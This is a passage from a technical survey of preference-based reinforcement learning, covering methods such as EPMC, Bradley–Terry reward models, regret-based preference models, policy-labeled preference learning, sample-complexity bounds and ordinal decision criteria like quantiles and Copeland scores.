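EPMC assumes that each run has a hidden return and that every step contributes roughly the same reward. The part of the return that lies ahead of a shared state then depends only on the length of the run and the number of steps left. For a run of L steps with l steps left, this share is

w = (1 − γ^(l+1)) / (1 − γ^(L+1))

If the winner's full return is x times the loser's, then its return from the shared state onwards is about

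y = x · w(winner) / w(loser)

times the loser's. The comparison shows only that x is above 1, so the program deliberately uses the lowest value, x = 1. It gives the winner's action a credit of y − 1 and discards the estimate if this is negative. For tasks with penalties instead of rewards, the directions reverse.

Suppose one run balances a pole for 100 steps and another for 50, with γ = 0.98. If the runs share a state after 20 steps, y is 1.28 and the winner's action gets a credit of 0.28. If they share a state after 40 steps, the credit is 1.63. The loser's last actions before the fall therefore count most heavily against it, which is reasonable for a falling pole. Taken literally, the formula gives the first action no credit, because w is 1 for both runs at the start.

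Wirth tested both methods on balancing a pole on a cart, the mountain car and the acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum that the program must swing upwards. A program decided the comparisons from the returns. EPMC learned steadily with a single comparison per round, while the equal-credit method sometimes needed many more:

| Task | Comparisons per round, equal credit | Comparisons per round, EPMC |
|---|---|---|
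| Cart and pole | 15 | 1 |
| Mountain car | 1 | 1 |
| Acrobot | 45 | 1 |

Once a method had the minimum number of comparisons it needed in a round, adding more to that round helped little. The extra comparisons were more useful for judging new runs after a policy update. Wirth didn't plot PBPI alongside these methods because, on the first two tasks, PBPI would have completed only one round with as many comparisons as EPMC needed to finish learning.

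The tasks suited EPMC unusually well. In all three, every step earns the same reward or penalty, so the length of a run determines its return. A program that has the lengths already has most of the information that the comparisons leave out. This also weakens one of Wirth's main conclusions, that the lack of feedback on individual steps matters more than not knowing how much better one run was than another. He inferred this because the policies improved only slightly when he gave the program the true ratio x, but in these tasks the lengths may have already supplied much of that knowledge.

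A separate test on a grid of 25 squares made the penalty for each step vary. The table shows how much worse EPMC's policies were than those of SARSA, which learned from the penalties directly:

| Average penalty | Standard deviation | Loss with comparisons | Loss with the true ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 3.33 | 16.4% | 11.7% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 16.66 | 17.1% | 11.5% |

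EPMC tolerates small variations, but with large ones it loses a sixth of the performance, and knowing the ratio starts to help.

According to *EPMC*, the method learned somewhat more slowly than SARSA(λ) but found policies that were almost as good or better. Wirth's later tests on the three main tasks were less favourable. With the same number of runs, SARSA did clearly better on the cart and pole, less clearly so on the acrobot, and only slightly better on the mountain car.

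### Judgments of single moves in chess

Another way to avoid the credit problem is to collect judgments about single actions or states. Wirth and Fürnkranz tried this in 2012 and 2014 with annotated chess games. Annotators consider the long-term prospects when they choose a symbol, so a program can use the symbol without working out which part of the game it refers to.

Wirth reports that their database contained 86,767 annotated games, which yielded 5.05 million preferences between positions and about 190,000 between moves. They compared positions only within the same game, because one annotator may call an advantage moderate that another would call decisive. They then used the preferences to set the weights in the evaluation function of Cuckoo, a strong open-source chess program. This function adds up weighted features of a position, such as material and the safety of the king. The learning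 method looked for weights that gave the better position in each pair a higher score, by a clear margin. Cuckoo still searched ahead, since the rules of chess give an exact model of what each move does.

The first study used the move preferences and 16 features. The program played better when it learned from more of the data, apart from an outlier at the smallest size. Its ratings were clearly above the 2,332 of a version with random weights but well below the 2,966 of the original, hand-tuned version. The annotations therefore contained useful information, though not enough to replace expert tuning.

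The choice of positions may be part of the reason. Annotators mark positions they find interesting, but a program that searches ahead also has to evaluate many lopsided positions that nobody would comment on. Adding positions in which one side had a decisive advantage improved the results. Wirth concludes that noise is the most serious problem with human preferences, because annotators make mistakes and contradict one another.

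A version of the credit problem also remained. An annotator who marks a position may be thinking of where it leads several moves later, and often writes down the moves that should follow. In 12 tournaments, Wirth compared four ways of choosing the position that a symbol refers to. With the 16 features, using the position at the end of the annotator's suggested line worked best, with an average rank of 1.0, compared with 2.5 for the position directly after the move. With a more detailed set of 650 features, the two ranks were almost equal, at 1.7 and 1.8.

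### Why order doesn't pass from state to state

Preferences have no counterpart to the Bellman equation, which passes credit back from a late state to the earlier actions that led to it. The example of peak toxicity showed one obstacle. Chance is a second, and it remains even when a judgment about the rest of a run doesn't depend on what came before.

If actions have deterministic outcomes, a ranking of states also ranks the actions that lead to them. When action a leads to state u, action b leads to state w, and u is better than w, then a is better than b. Now suppose that a leads to u or v with equal probability, and that w ranks between them, as in the earlier choice between policies A and B. With numerical values, we could use the Bellman equation to average the values of u and v, then compare the result with the value of w. A ranking has no values to average, so it can't determine whether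 a is better than b.

Comparisons within a state show which action is better in u and which is better in w, but not whether a run from u is better than a run from w, so they don't determine how u, v and w rank. For the same reason, the best local choices can produce a policy that loses overall.

Suppose an illness turns out to be mild or severe with equal probability, and doctors grade the results from worst to best as bad, poor, fair and good. Mild cases always end with a fair result. For severe cases there are two treatments:

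| Treatment | Bad | Poor | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Second | 60% | 0% | 40% |

Among severe cases, the first treatment wins 60% of comparisons, so a program that compares actions within each state would choose it. But if someone compares random patients under the two policies without matching them by severity, the policy that uses the second treatment wins 45% of the time, loses 30% and ties 25%. A poor result loses to the fair result of a mild case, whereas a good result beats it. The two policies differ only in severe cases, yet this comparison favors the policy whose treatment loses most comparisons in those cases.

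This partly answers the question the 2012 researchers left open about when local preferences between actions are enough to find a globally good policy. They are enough if they follow the expected return, by the policy improvement theorem. They are also enough if they follow stochastic dominance and the order of outcomes doesn't depend on the past. The probability that a policy reaches a given standard is an average over the states it may encounter, so raising that probability in one state cannot lower it overall. Win probabilities lack this property because they also depend on how runs from different states compare.

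### What a hidden return restores

In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) identified an assumption that makes local comparisons sufficient. They suppose that each trajectory has a hidden return between 0 and 1 and that the learner aims to maximise its expected value. The learner sees only comparisons, and adding the same amount to every return would leave these unchanged, so it cannot recover the action values themselves.

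Even when every trajectory has a hidden numerical return, comparisons can favor the policy with the lower expected return. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a risky policy returns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while a safe policy always returns 0.01. The risky policy has ten times the expected return, but a judge who always picks the trajectory with the higher return would choose the risky policy's only 10% of the time. Xu and colleagues also prove that three policies can beat one another in a cycle even when the comparisons are error-free.

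They therefore assume a link between the size of a difference and how often the better policy wins. For some constant C > 0, whenever policy π₁ has a higher expected return than π₂ from state s,

P(π₁ beats π₂ from s) − 1/2 ≥ C · (V^π₁(s) − V^π₂(s))

This holds if the judge's probability of choosing the better trajectory exceeds one half by an amount proportional to the difference in return. It also holds in a deterministic environment if the judge chooses correctly with a fixed probability above one half whenever two returns differ.

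Under this assumption, the judge's mistakes are useful because their rate depends on the size of the difference in return, which a perfect judge's choices would not reveal. Suppose the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with the returns as hidden values. The judge would choose a return of 1 over 0.01 about 73% of the time, and 0 over 0.01 about 49.7% of the time. Overall, the risky policy, which has the higher expected return, would now win about 52% of comparisons. Whether people's mistakes follow this pattern is an empirical question, and a nearly perfect judge in a random environment can violate the assumption.

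With a resettable simulator, the method of Xu and colleagues starts at the last step and works backwards. In each state it runs a dueling bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly compares two options and eventually returns one that beats or nearly ties with all the others. Here the options are the actions in that state. To compare two actions, the program takes each one, follows the policy it has already learned for the later steps, and compares the resulting trajectories. As in PBPI, the runs differ only in their first action and in chance. But the later policy is already close to optimal when the program evaluates the earlier actions, so it needs only one pass through the states instead of repeated rounds.

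Suppose there are S states, A actions and H steps, and the final policy may fall short of the best expected return by at most ε. Errors at different steps add up, so the program allows an error of about ε/H at each step. Detecting a difference that small takes on the order of (H/ε)² comparisons per action. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, the total number of comparisons therefore grows in proportion to

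H² · S · A · log(S/δ) / ε²

This figure also requires preferences to be consistent in strength. If policy A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must beat C at least as clearly as A beats B and at least as clearly as B beats C.

For 100 states, four actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4 million comparisons, not counting the logarithm and an unspecified constant. Xu and colleagues show that the number any method needs grows at least with SA/ε², which is 40,000 here before constants. Measured in runs, their guarantee is close to the best known one for learning from numerical rewards, so in theory learning from comparisons need not take many more runs if the assumption holds. But people could not in practice supply millions of judgments for such a small problem. The method also treats every state separately, whereas PBPI's label ranker generalises across states.

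A second version works without resets. For each state, the program sets a reward of 1 for arriving there and uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to learn how to reach it. It tries one of the two actions the first time it arrives and the other the second time, then compares the two continuations. This version needs about as many comparisons as the first but many more steps. It spends less effort on states the program can rarely reach, which does little harm because they contribute little to the expected return.

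Xu and colleagues tested this version on a 4 × 4 grid and on random problems with 20 states, with comparisons generated by the Bradley–Terry model. It did better than EPMC and another method on both, and EPMC hardly improved with more data. These results don't show that EPMC is worse in general, because the rewards varied from step to step, contrary to EPMC's main assumption, and the number of runs was at most eight times the number of non-final states. Xu and colleagues also used EPMC's default settings, whereas Wirth had tuned them for each task.

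### Ways around the missing equation

The other method in that test came from Novoseller, Wei and colleagues' *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019). It uses comparisons of whole trajectories to estimate a probability distribution over the hidden reward of each action in each state. This treats credit assignment as statistical inference, and the estimate includes the uncertainty about which action deserves the credit. Xu and colleagues object that the method's guarantee holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity, and that the data it needs could grow exponentially with the length of a run.

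*Human-in-the-loop* (2022) avoids crediting individual actions. Its algorithm learns how the environment behaves and which of two trajectories a person is likely to prefer. It keeps a set of policies that could still be nearly optimal, runs the two most useful for exploration, and asks for a comparison. Because the algorithm chooses between whole policies, it doesn't have to pass preferences from one state to another.

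*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) again assumes a hidden reward. It treats a comparison as a weaker form of a single score at the end of a run, and it guarantees the same bound on the data needed for both kinds of feedback. This guarantee relies on a Bradley–Terry type of model, in which comparisons carry information about the underlying returns. All of these methods either search among complete policies or estimate numbers that the ordinary Bellman equation can use, and none provides a Bellman equation that works from order alone.

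## Estimating a hidden return from comparisons

The Bellman equation requires numerical rewards, so most preference-based methods estimate them. They assume a hidden return, search for a reward function that makes the judge's choices likely, and pass it to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. PBPI skips this estimation and uses the comparisons to train the policy directly.

### The probability of a choice

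Let r̂(s, a) be the estimated reward for taking action a in state s, and let R̂(σ) be the sum of these estimates along trajectory σ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge prefers σ₁ to σ₂ with probability

P(σ₁ ⊐ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R̂(σ₁) − R̂(σ₂))))

Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.731 and a lead of 3 gives 0.953. The program adjusts r̂ to minimise the loss

−Σ [ μ · log P(σ₁ ⊐ σ₂) + (1 − μ) · log P(σ₂ ⊐ σ₁) ]

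where the sum runs over all comparisons. The label μ is 1 if the judge chose σ₁, 0 if the judge chose σ₂, and 0.5 if the judge called them equal. Confident mistakes cost the most. If the model gave the judge's choice a probability of 0.953, that comparison adds only 0.05 to the loss, but if the model gave it 0.047, the comparison adds 3.05.

The program reduces the loss by raising the estimated reward of every step in the winning trajectory and lowering that of every step in the losing one. These changes cancel out for steps that occur in both. When the courier from the previous section compares two trips that both use the motorway, her answer changes only the estimated rewards of the car parks. If the trips vary enough, the model can also learn that the road matters more than the car park.

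The model has no place for incomparable trajectories. The closest label is 0.5, but this means indifference.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

If the judge never makes a mistake, each comparison gives only an inequality between two returns. Doubling every reward preserves these inequalities, so the comparisons don't determine the scale of the rewards. Scaling up rewards that fit the comparisons also keeps lowering the loss, because it makes the judge's choices more probable under the model. The program therefore needs some other limit on the size of the rewards.

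If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, the judge's error rate sets the scale of the learned reward. Picking the better trajectory 73.1% of the time implies a difference in return of 1, and picking it 88.1% of the time implies a difference of 2. The comparisons therefore can't distinguish a more careful judge from one who faces larger differences. The scale doesn't affect which policy maximises the learned reward, but it matters if the program adds that reward to another term, such as a penalty for energy use, or combines comparisons from judges who differ in how careful they are.

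Error-free comparisons also can't settle a choice like the earlier one between policies A and B. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a safe action that returns 0 and a risky one that loses 10 or wins a prize with equal probability. The risky action is better only if the prize is above 10, but the three results have the same order whether the prize is 9 or 11.

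A program could eventually estimate the size of the prize from a Bradley–Terry judge's mistakes. This judge would choose the safe result over a prize of 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and over a prize of 11 about once in 60,000. A program that relied on these comparisons would need tens of thousands of them to tell a prize of 9 from a prize of 11.

Judges often compare segments, which are short stretches of a trajectory, and this causes a similar problem even when nothing is random. Suppose a shortcut takes one step with a reward of −10, while the long way round takes two steps with a reward of −4 each. The long way is better, with a return of −8. If its steps have a reward of −6 each instead, the shortcut is better. But a judge who compares single steps without error gives the same answers in both cases, because −4 and −6 are both better than −10. Knox and colleagues show how to construct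 a task like this for any fixed segment length.

The comparisons may also fail to reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. Whether they do depends on the lengths of the trajectories. Suppose one trajectory has a return of 4 over three steps and another has a return of 3 over five steps:

| Reward function | Three-step return | Five-step return | Probability of preferring the three-step trajectory |
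|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 0.731 |
| 1 added per step | 7 | 8 | 0.269 |

If both trajectories had the same number of steps, adding the constant would raise both returns equally and leave the probability unchanged. The program therefore can't infer the constant from comparisons between equally long trajectories, however many it collects and however noisy they are.

The constant doesn't matter if every run from a given state has the same length, but it can reverse the goal if runs can end early. For example, changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 makes a program try never to finish instead of finishing as soon as possible. In grid tasks where runs can end early, Knox and colleagues found that learning from summed rewards performed extremely badly unless they added a workaround. They suggest that this weakness may partly explain why researchers often force all runs to the same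 length.

Single-step comparisons also give no information about the discount factor γ. Even if they showed that the street vendor earns 1 at the corner, 2 at the square and nothing on a day she moves, we would still need to know whether γ is above 0.5 to decide whether she should leave the corner.

### Learning from a few dozen judgments

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, proposed an early version of this approach at the same 2011 conference where PBPI appeared. They wanted to train swarms of small robots, for which good simulators are rarely available. Their method scores complete policies by how the robot behaves, and has four steps:

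1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. An expert ranks the demonstration against all the earlier ones.
3. The program learns a score that agrees with the ranking.
4. The robot tries out new policies without the expert, and the program picks the next one to demonstrate.

To describe a policy's behaviour, the program groups similar sensor and motor readings and records the share of time the robot spends in each group. The policy's score is a weighted sum of these shares, so each weight estimates the reward for a type of situation. A ranking support vector machine finds the smallest weights that score each policy at least 1 point above any worse one, with a penalty for each shortfall. The 1-point margin sets the scale by convention. Situations the robot hasn't met yet have a weight of 0, so the program adds a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour.

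With the learned score, the robot reached the target in a simulated maze after an average of 39 demonstrations, compared with 140 when the search used the expert's preferences directly. In a task where two robots had to explore together, the learned score reduced the number of demonstrations about tenfold. The score gave no such advantage when the program learned it from the weights of the robot's neural network instead of the robot's behaviour, because a small change in those weights can alter the behaviour completely.

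The count of 39 understates the work involved. Placing the last demonstration in the ranking could take six comparisons. In the maze, the robot also made about 70 runs of its own between demonstrations. The method reduces the number of human judgments, which are harder to obtain than runs, but it still needs thousands of runs. A program supplied the expert's judgments, based on how close the robot came to the target and how soon it got there.

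Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, reduced the feedback to one comparison per demonstration, between the new trajectory and the best one so far. This makes the choice of demonstration more important. Their program considers every set of weights w that agrees with the answers so far and looks for the trajectory u with the highest value of

E_w[ max(score of u, score of the current best) ]

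This is the expected score of whichever trajectory the judge prefers. Suppose three sets of weights are equally plausible and the current best scores 5 under all of them:

| Candidate | Score under each set of weights | Average score | Expected score of the preferred trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Bold | 9, 3, 3 | 5 | 6.33 |

The program would demonstrate the bold candidate despite its lower average, because it keeps the current best if the judge rejects the candidate and gains a lot if the judge prefers it. Computing this average exactly is impractical with many weights, so APRIL uses one representative set of weights for each possible answer.

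Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on the mountain car and a 12-month version of the chemotherapy simulation. After 15 comparisons, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward from an expert's demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning was faster, taking two rounds for chemotherapy and seven for the mountain car, but it started with a good trajectory. PBPI needs 300 comparisons per round even in the small setup that Wirth considered.

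However, APRIL's chemotherapy comparisons were easier than PBPI's. The judging program preferred whichever treatment had the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end, so the hidden number that APRIL assumes did exist. In the PBPI experiment, survival took priority and many pairs were incomparable.

Both of Akrour's methods search directly for a good policy. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) instead uses the learned reward to estimate action values, which brings back the Bellman equation. In each round, the method updates its reward function, re-estimates action values from it, and improves the policy while limiting how far it can move from the old one. It then collects 10 trajectories and requests one comparison between a promising new trajectory and the best so far. The method doesn't require a resettable simulator, and it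 doesn't have to plan informative experiments because the limit on policy changes preserves enough randomness for exploration.

The program made two comparisons in the first round and one in each later round, for a total of 16 on the acrobot, 26 on balancing a bicycle and 41 on swinging up a pendulum. On the acrobot, its median return was −211.3, compared with −385.2 for EPMC under the same conditions. Few random runs on this task reach the goal, so the researchers made sure that every test run found a usable preference within its first three rounds. Without this help, the program might have needed more comparisons.

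Wirth and colleagues also compared a Bayesian method of estimating the reward, which tracks uncertainty, with a simple linear program that restricts every weight to between −1 and 1. The linear program took less than 0.1 seconds per estimate, whereas the Bayesian method took 80 to 150 seconds. The linear program did better on a grid task, and the two were about equal on the bicycle task. On the pendulum task, the linear program learned fastest at first, but one Bayesian version later overtook it. In all these tests, the preferences came from a computer program that compared actual returns or the number of steps to the goal.

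*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network as the reward model. The network assigns a reward to each step and learns from comparisons of segments, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Knox and colleagues describe this as the dominant approach in later research. They point out that nearly all of that research assumes people judge a segment only by the rewards within it.

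### Do people judge by summed reward?

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step and is five steps from its destination. In one segment it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another it drives two steps away. Both segments have a summed reward of −2, so the model predicts that people will choose between them at random, even though almost anyone would prefer the first.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best possible ones. Let V*(s) be the value of state s under an optimal policy, and Q*(s, a) the value of taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of a segment is

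Σ [ V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ]

where the sum runs over its steps. The probability of preferring σ₁ is then the logistic function of regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁).

If nothing is random, the regret is the value at the start minus the sum of the reward collected and the value at the end. Driving towards the destination has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Driving away ends seven steps from the destination, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the segment that drives towards the destination about 98% of the time.

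The summed-reward and regret models make the same predictions if both trajectories start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Their predictions can differ for short segments or when chance affects the outcome. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high return, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. The summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer this trajectory to one where the person kept the money, while the regret model predicts the opposite.

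Regret also removes the ambiguity in the choice between the safe action and the gamble. A judge who compares runs by regret prefers the gamble whenever the prize is above 10, even if the gamble lost in that run. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons are enough to find the optimal policies, whether or not the judge makes mistakes. Optimal segments are exactly those with zero regret, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are optimal in each state.

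This guarantee assumes that the judge can already tell good decisions from bad ones. That is plausible for driving a van around a small map but less so for a task nobody does well. The assumption also removes an advantage of comparing results, which is that a judge can recognise a better outcome without knowing how to produce it.

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by recruiting participants online and teaching them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 map. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants played the game, then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task and discarded all "can't tell" answers, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

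Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the segment that left the van in a better position. The regret model also predicted choices it had not been trained on more accurately:

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the loss into a geometric average. The regret model does better, but neither predicts people's choices well.

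With roughly 180 or more preferences, the regret and summed-reward models both always led to near-optimal policies, though the regret model's policies were nearly always slightly better. With between about 18 and 90 preferences, the regret model reached near-optimal performance more often. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, its policy was worse than acting at random.

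This is good evidence that people consider where a segment leads. It doesn't show how they treat luck, because the delivery game had no randomness. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes a third model, based on the change in expected return over a segment, and reports that it also fits these data better than summed reward. When nothing is random, this change is the regret with the opposite sign, so the delivery game can't distinguish this model from the regret model.

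*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by summed reward. The program then learns the advantage of each action, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), and treats it as a reward. In the van example, a step towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2.

This mistake can be harmless. The highest advantage in each state already identifies the best action, so the program could act on it without planning ahead. A learned advantage is therefore close to PBPI's ranking of actions, but it also measures how much better one action is than another. The undetermined constant can make the mistake harmful. If the program overestimates every advantage by 0.1, the best actions seem to earn 0.1 per step, and a program that maximises the total would keep driving instead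 of arriving.

### When segments come from different policies

In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) criticise this account of regret for evaluating each action as if the best possible actions followed, when many datasets contain runs from policies of very different quality. They call the resulting error a likelihood mismatch and propose labelling each segment with the policy that produced it.

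In the street vendor example, one vendor moves every day and earns nothing, while another always sells at the corner and has a return of 10. A judge who knows how both will carry on prefers the second. A program given only this preference and the vendors' first actions will wrongly rate staying above leaving. If both vendors acted optimally afterwards, leaving would return 18 and staying for another day would return 17.2, so the first vendor's mistake was to keep moving.

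With the policy labels, the regret of an action becomes V*(s) − Q^π(s, a), where π is the policy the vendor actually follows. Leaving the corner then has a regret of 18 and staying has a regret of 8. This difference explains the judge's choice without implying that staying is the better action.

The method uses these regrets to train a policy directly, without a separate reward model, an idea it shares with direct preference optimisation. It assumes that policies earn a bonus for randomness, with weight α. Under this assumption, an optimal policy π* satisfies

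Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = α · log π*(a | s)

so the log-probability of an action can replace its advantage. Cho and colleagues prove that the extra regret from following π afterwards is α times the expected discounted difference between π and π* in later states. They measure this difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities.

They tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks. The table shows success rates in percent on data from policies of mixed quality, with one comparison per segment. The second method also learns a policy directly but assumes that actions after the segment are optimal. The third learns a reward function first.

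| Task | With policy labels | Without policy labels | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 83.8 | 18.0 | 48.0 |
| Button press | 83.5 | 50.8 | 71.0 |
| Door opening | 34.3 | 18.5 | 44.1 |
| Drawer opening | 60.8 | 32.1 | 47.5 |
| Plate sliding | 71.2 | 67.3 | 72.0 |
| Sweeping | 63.3 | 55.5 | 64.3 |

The labels helped on every task, and helped very much on bin picking. Learning a reward was clearly better for opening doors and slightly better for two other tasks, although it used a much larger model. When Cho and colleagues replaced the true labels with guesses, performance fell slightly on data from similar policies and substantially on mixed data.

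A trained program made the comparisons by estimating this kind of regret, so the test favoured a method that assumes comparisons depend on it. These results therefore don't show that people judge by regret.

### How many comparisons are enough?

The small experiments needed only a few dozen comparisons, but theoretical guarantees require far more. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, where returns lie between 0 and 1, the number of runs needed to come within ε of the best expected return grows in proportion to

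C · d · H³ / ε²

apart from logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps, and d measures the complexity of the functions that the program can learn. C, the coverability, is low if a single mix of states and actions covers what every policy is likely to visit. With C, d and H all equal to 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10 million. Doubling the length of the runs multiplies this by eight.

This bound, mentioned earlier, covers both final scores and comparisons. But some tasks are far harder without a reward at every step. The paper constructs a two-step task with d reward features that can be learned in about d²/ε² runs with step-by-step rewards, but requires a number of runs that grows exponentially with d when the only score comes at the end, even if the program knows exactly how the environment behaves. This is consistent with the first formula because C can itself be enormous.

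The theory also shows that the common practice of fitting a reward model first and then using it to choose what to explore can fail. An inaccurate model can keep the program in regions where it learns nothing new, so in the worst case no amount of data is enough. The paper's algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward function and the action values together and favouring optimistic estimates that still fit the data. The solution is theoretical because the optimisation is hard to compute except in simpler cases such as deterministic environments.

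*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that starts with a fixed set of comparisons and can then ask for more. Only the quality of its final policy counts. The paper describes the judge who supplied the initial data with two numbers, β for how consistently the judge follows their own view and λ for how accurate that view is. β multiplies the difference in returns in the Bradley–Terry formula, so comparisons alone can't distinguish a consistent judge from large rewards. A judge with a low λ has the wrong reward function in mind, and asking the same person again won't correct it.

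The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and another over how the environment might behave. In each round, it draws two guesses, each covering both the reward and the environment. It computes the best policy for each guess, runs both policies once and obtains a judgment of which trajectory is better. The comparison is useful when the two guesses imply different behaviour. As the distributions narrow, the guesses become more alike.

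The guaranteed limit on the final policy's shortfall is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons. Better initial data also strengthen the guarantee. For example, in a problem with 100 states, four actions and 10 steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the final policy might be allowed to fall short by 1 point out of a possible 10. Guaranteeing this with 70% probability requires about 240 million further comparisons if the initial data have a 50% chance of failing to identify a near-optimal policy, but about 4 million if that chance is 1%.

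These totals are upper limits that must hold even for very unfavourable tasks, so they don't predict what a typical task needs. The experiments with 15 to 41 comparisons used simulated judges, as well as features that let the program generalise from one state to another. They also measured average or median performance, with no guarantee for any single run.

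## Choosing by order alone

Methods that estimate a hidden return turn comparisons into numbers before choosing an action. A learner could instead keep only the order of the outcomes and apply a rule for choosing between random results. Stochastic dominance is one such rule, but it often leaves a safe option and a risky one unordered. Other criteria nearly always rank the options, but each assumes something about how much risk is acceptable, because the order of the outcomes doesn't determine that.

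### Win probability, quantiles and references

Suppose a video game character stands in front of a gap. It can stay where it is or jump. If it jumps, it gets further with probability 0.7 and dies with probability 0.3. If death scores 0, staying scores m and getting further scores 1, jumping has the higher expected score whenever m is below 0.7.

PBPI compares pairs of actions by win probability, which favours jumping here because the jump gives the better result 70% of the time. More generally, this criterion favours a gamble between a worse and a better outcome over a guaranteed middle one whenever the gamble's chance of success is above one half. This is equivalent to always setting m to 0.5, regardless of whether the worst outcome is death or the loss of a coin.

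A quantile describes a chosen point in the distribution of outcomes. Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, define two versions for a share τ between 0 and 1:

lower τ-quantile = the worst outcome g with P(g or worse) ≥ τ

upper τ-quantile = the best outcome g with P(g or better) ≥ 1 − τ

At τ = 0.5 these are medians, the ordinal counterpart of the mean. The lower and upper medians usually agree, but if three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 from worst to best, the lower median is the worst outcome and the upper median is the middle one. In the game, the median result of jumping is to get further, so by that criterion the character should jump. At τ = 0.2 the quantile for jumping is death, so the character should stand still. Companies often use quantiles when they want most customers, not just the average one, to get good service. Gilbert and Weng cite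 Amazon, which optimises the 99.9% quantile for its cloud services.

The remaining approach compares every result with a fixed reference. Paul Weng introduced Markov decision processes with ordered grades as rewards in 2011, along with preferences based on reference points. One way to use a reference is to score each outcome by its chance of beating a random draw from a reference distribution, counting a tie as half a win. Two references give opposite answers in the game:

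| Reference | Death | Same place | Further | Stand still | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each outcome one third of the time | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Death 80%, same place 20% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The three middle columns are ordinary numerical scores, so a learner can average them and use the Bellman equation. The choice of reference now determines the answer, just as the choice of m did, but a reference can be easier to defend than a number. For example, a hospital could use the results of its current standard treatment as its reference.

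### Preferences that form a cycle

Win probability needs neither a reference nor a value of τ, but it can fail to produce a best option. Suppose three actions lead to outcomes on a scale of nine grades, where 9 is best, and each action has three equally likely results:

| Action | Possible grades | Median |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 4 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 6 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

Comparing A with B gives nine equally likely pairs. A's 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, while its 9 beats all three of B's grades, so A wins five of the nine pairs. B also beats C in five of nine pairs, and C beats A in five. Every comparison is correct, and the grades themselves have a clear order.

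A program that always switches to an action that beats its current one would cycle from B to A to C and back to B. PBPI's voting would produce a tie, because with correct models each action would get one win and one loss. Ranking by median puts B first, even though A beats B more often than not. Treating the grades as numbers also leaves a tie, since all three actions average 5.

### Racing policies against each other

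Voting theorists have long dealt with such cycles, because majorities of voters can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), who ran the later chemotherapy comparison with PBPI, borrowed two ideas from voting theory. The first is the Smith set, the smallest group of options in which every member beats every option outside the group. If a fourth action D always gives grade 1, the Smith set is A, B and C, since each of them beats D. The second is the Copeland score, the number of other options that an option beats. Here A, B and C each score 2, and D scores 0.

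Ranking options by Copeland score always places members of the Smith set above the rest. If m of the K options are in the set, each member beats at least the K − m options outside it. An outside option loses to all m members and can't beat itself, so it beats at most K − m − 1.

To estimate these scores, the researchers developed a racing algorithm, which keeps running the options until it can tell which are best. After n runs of each of two options, it compares all n² pairs of results and calculates the share that each option wins, counting incomparable pairs as half a win for both. It then puts a margin of error around this estimate:

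± √( ln(2K²N/δ) / 2n )

Here N is the maximum number of runs per option and δ is the acceptable probability of a wrong result. The program decides which option wins once the interval lies entirely above or below one half. It stops comparing two options when it has decided between them, or when it has already determined whether each belongs among the best.

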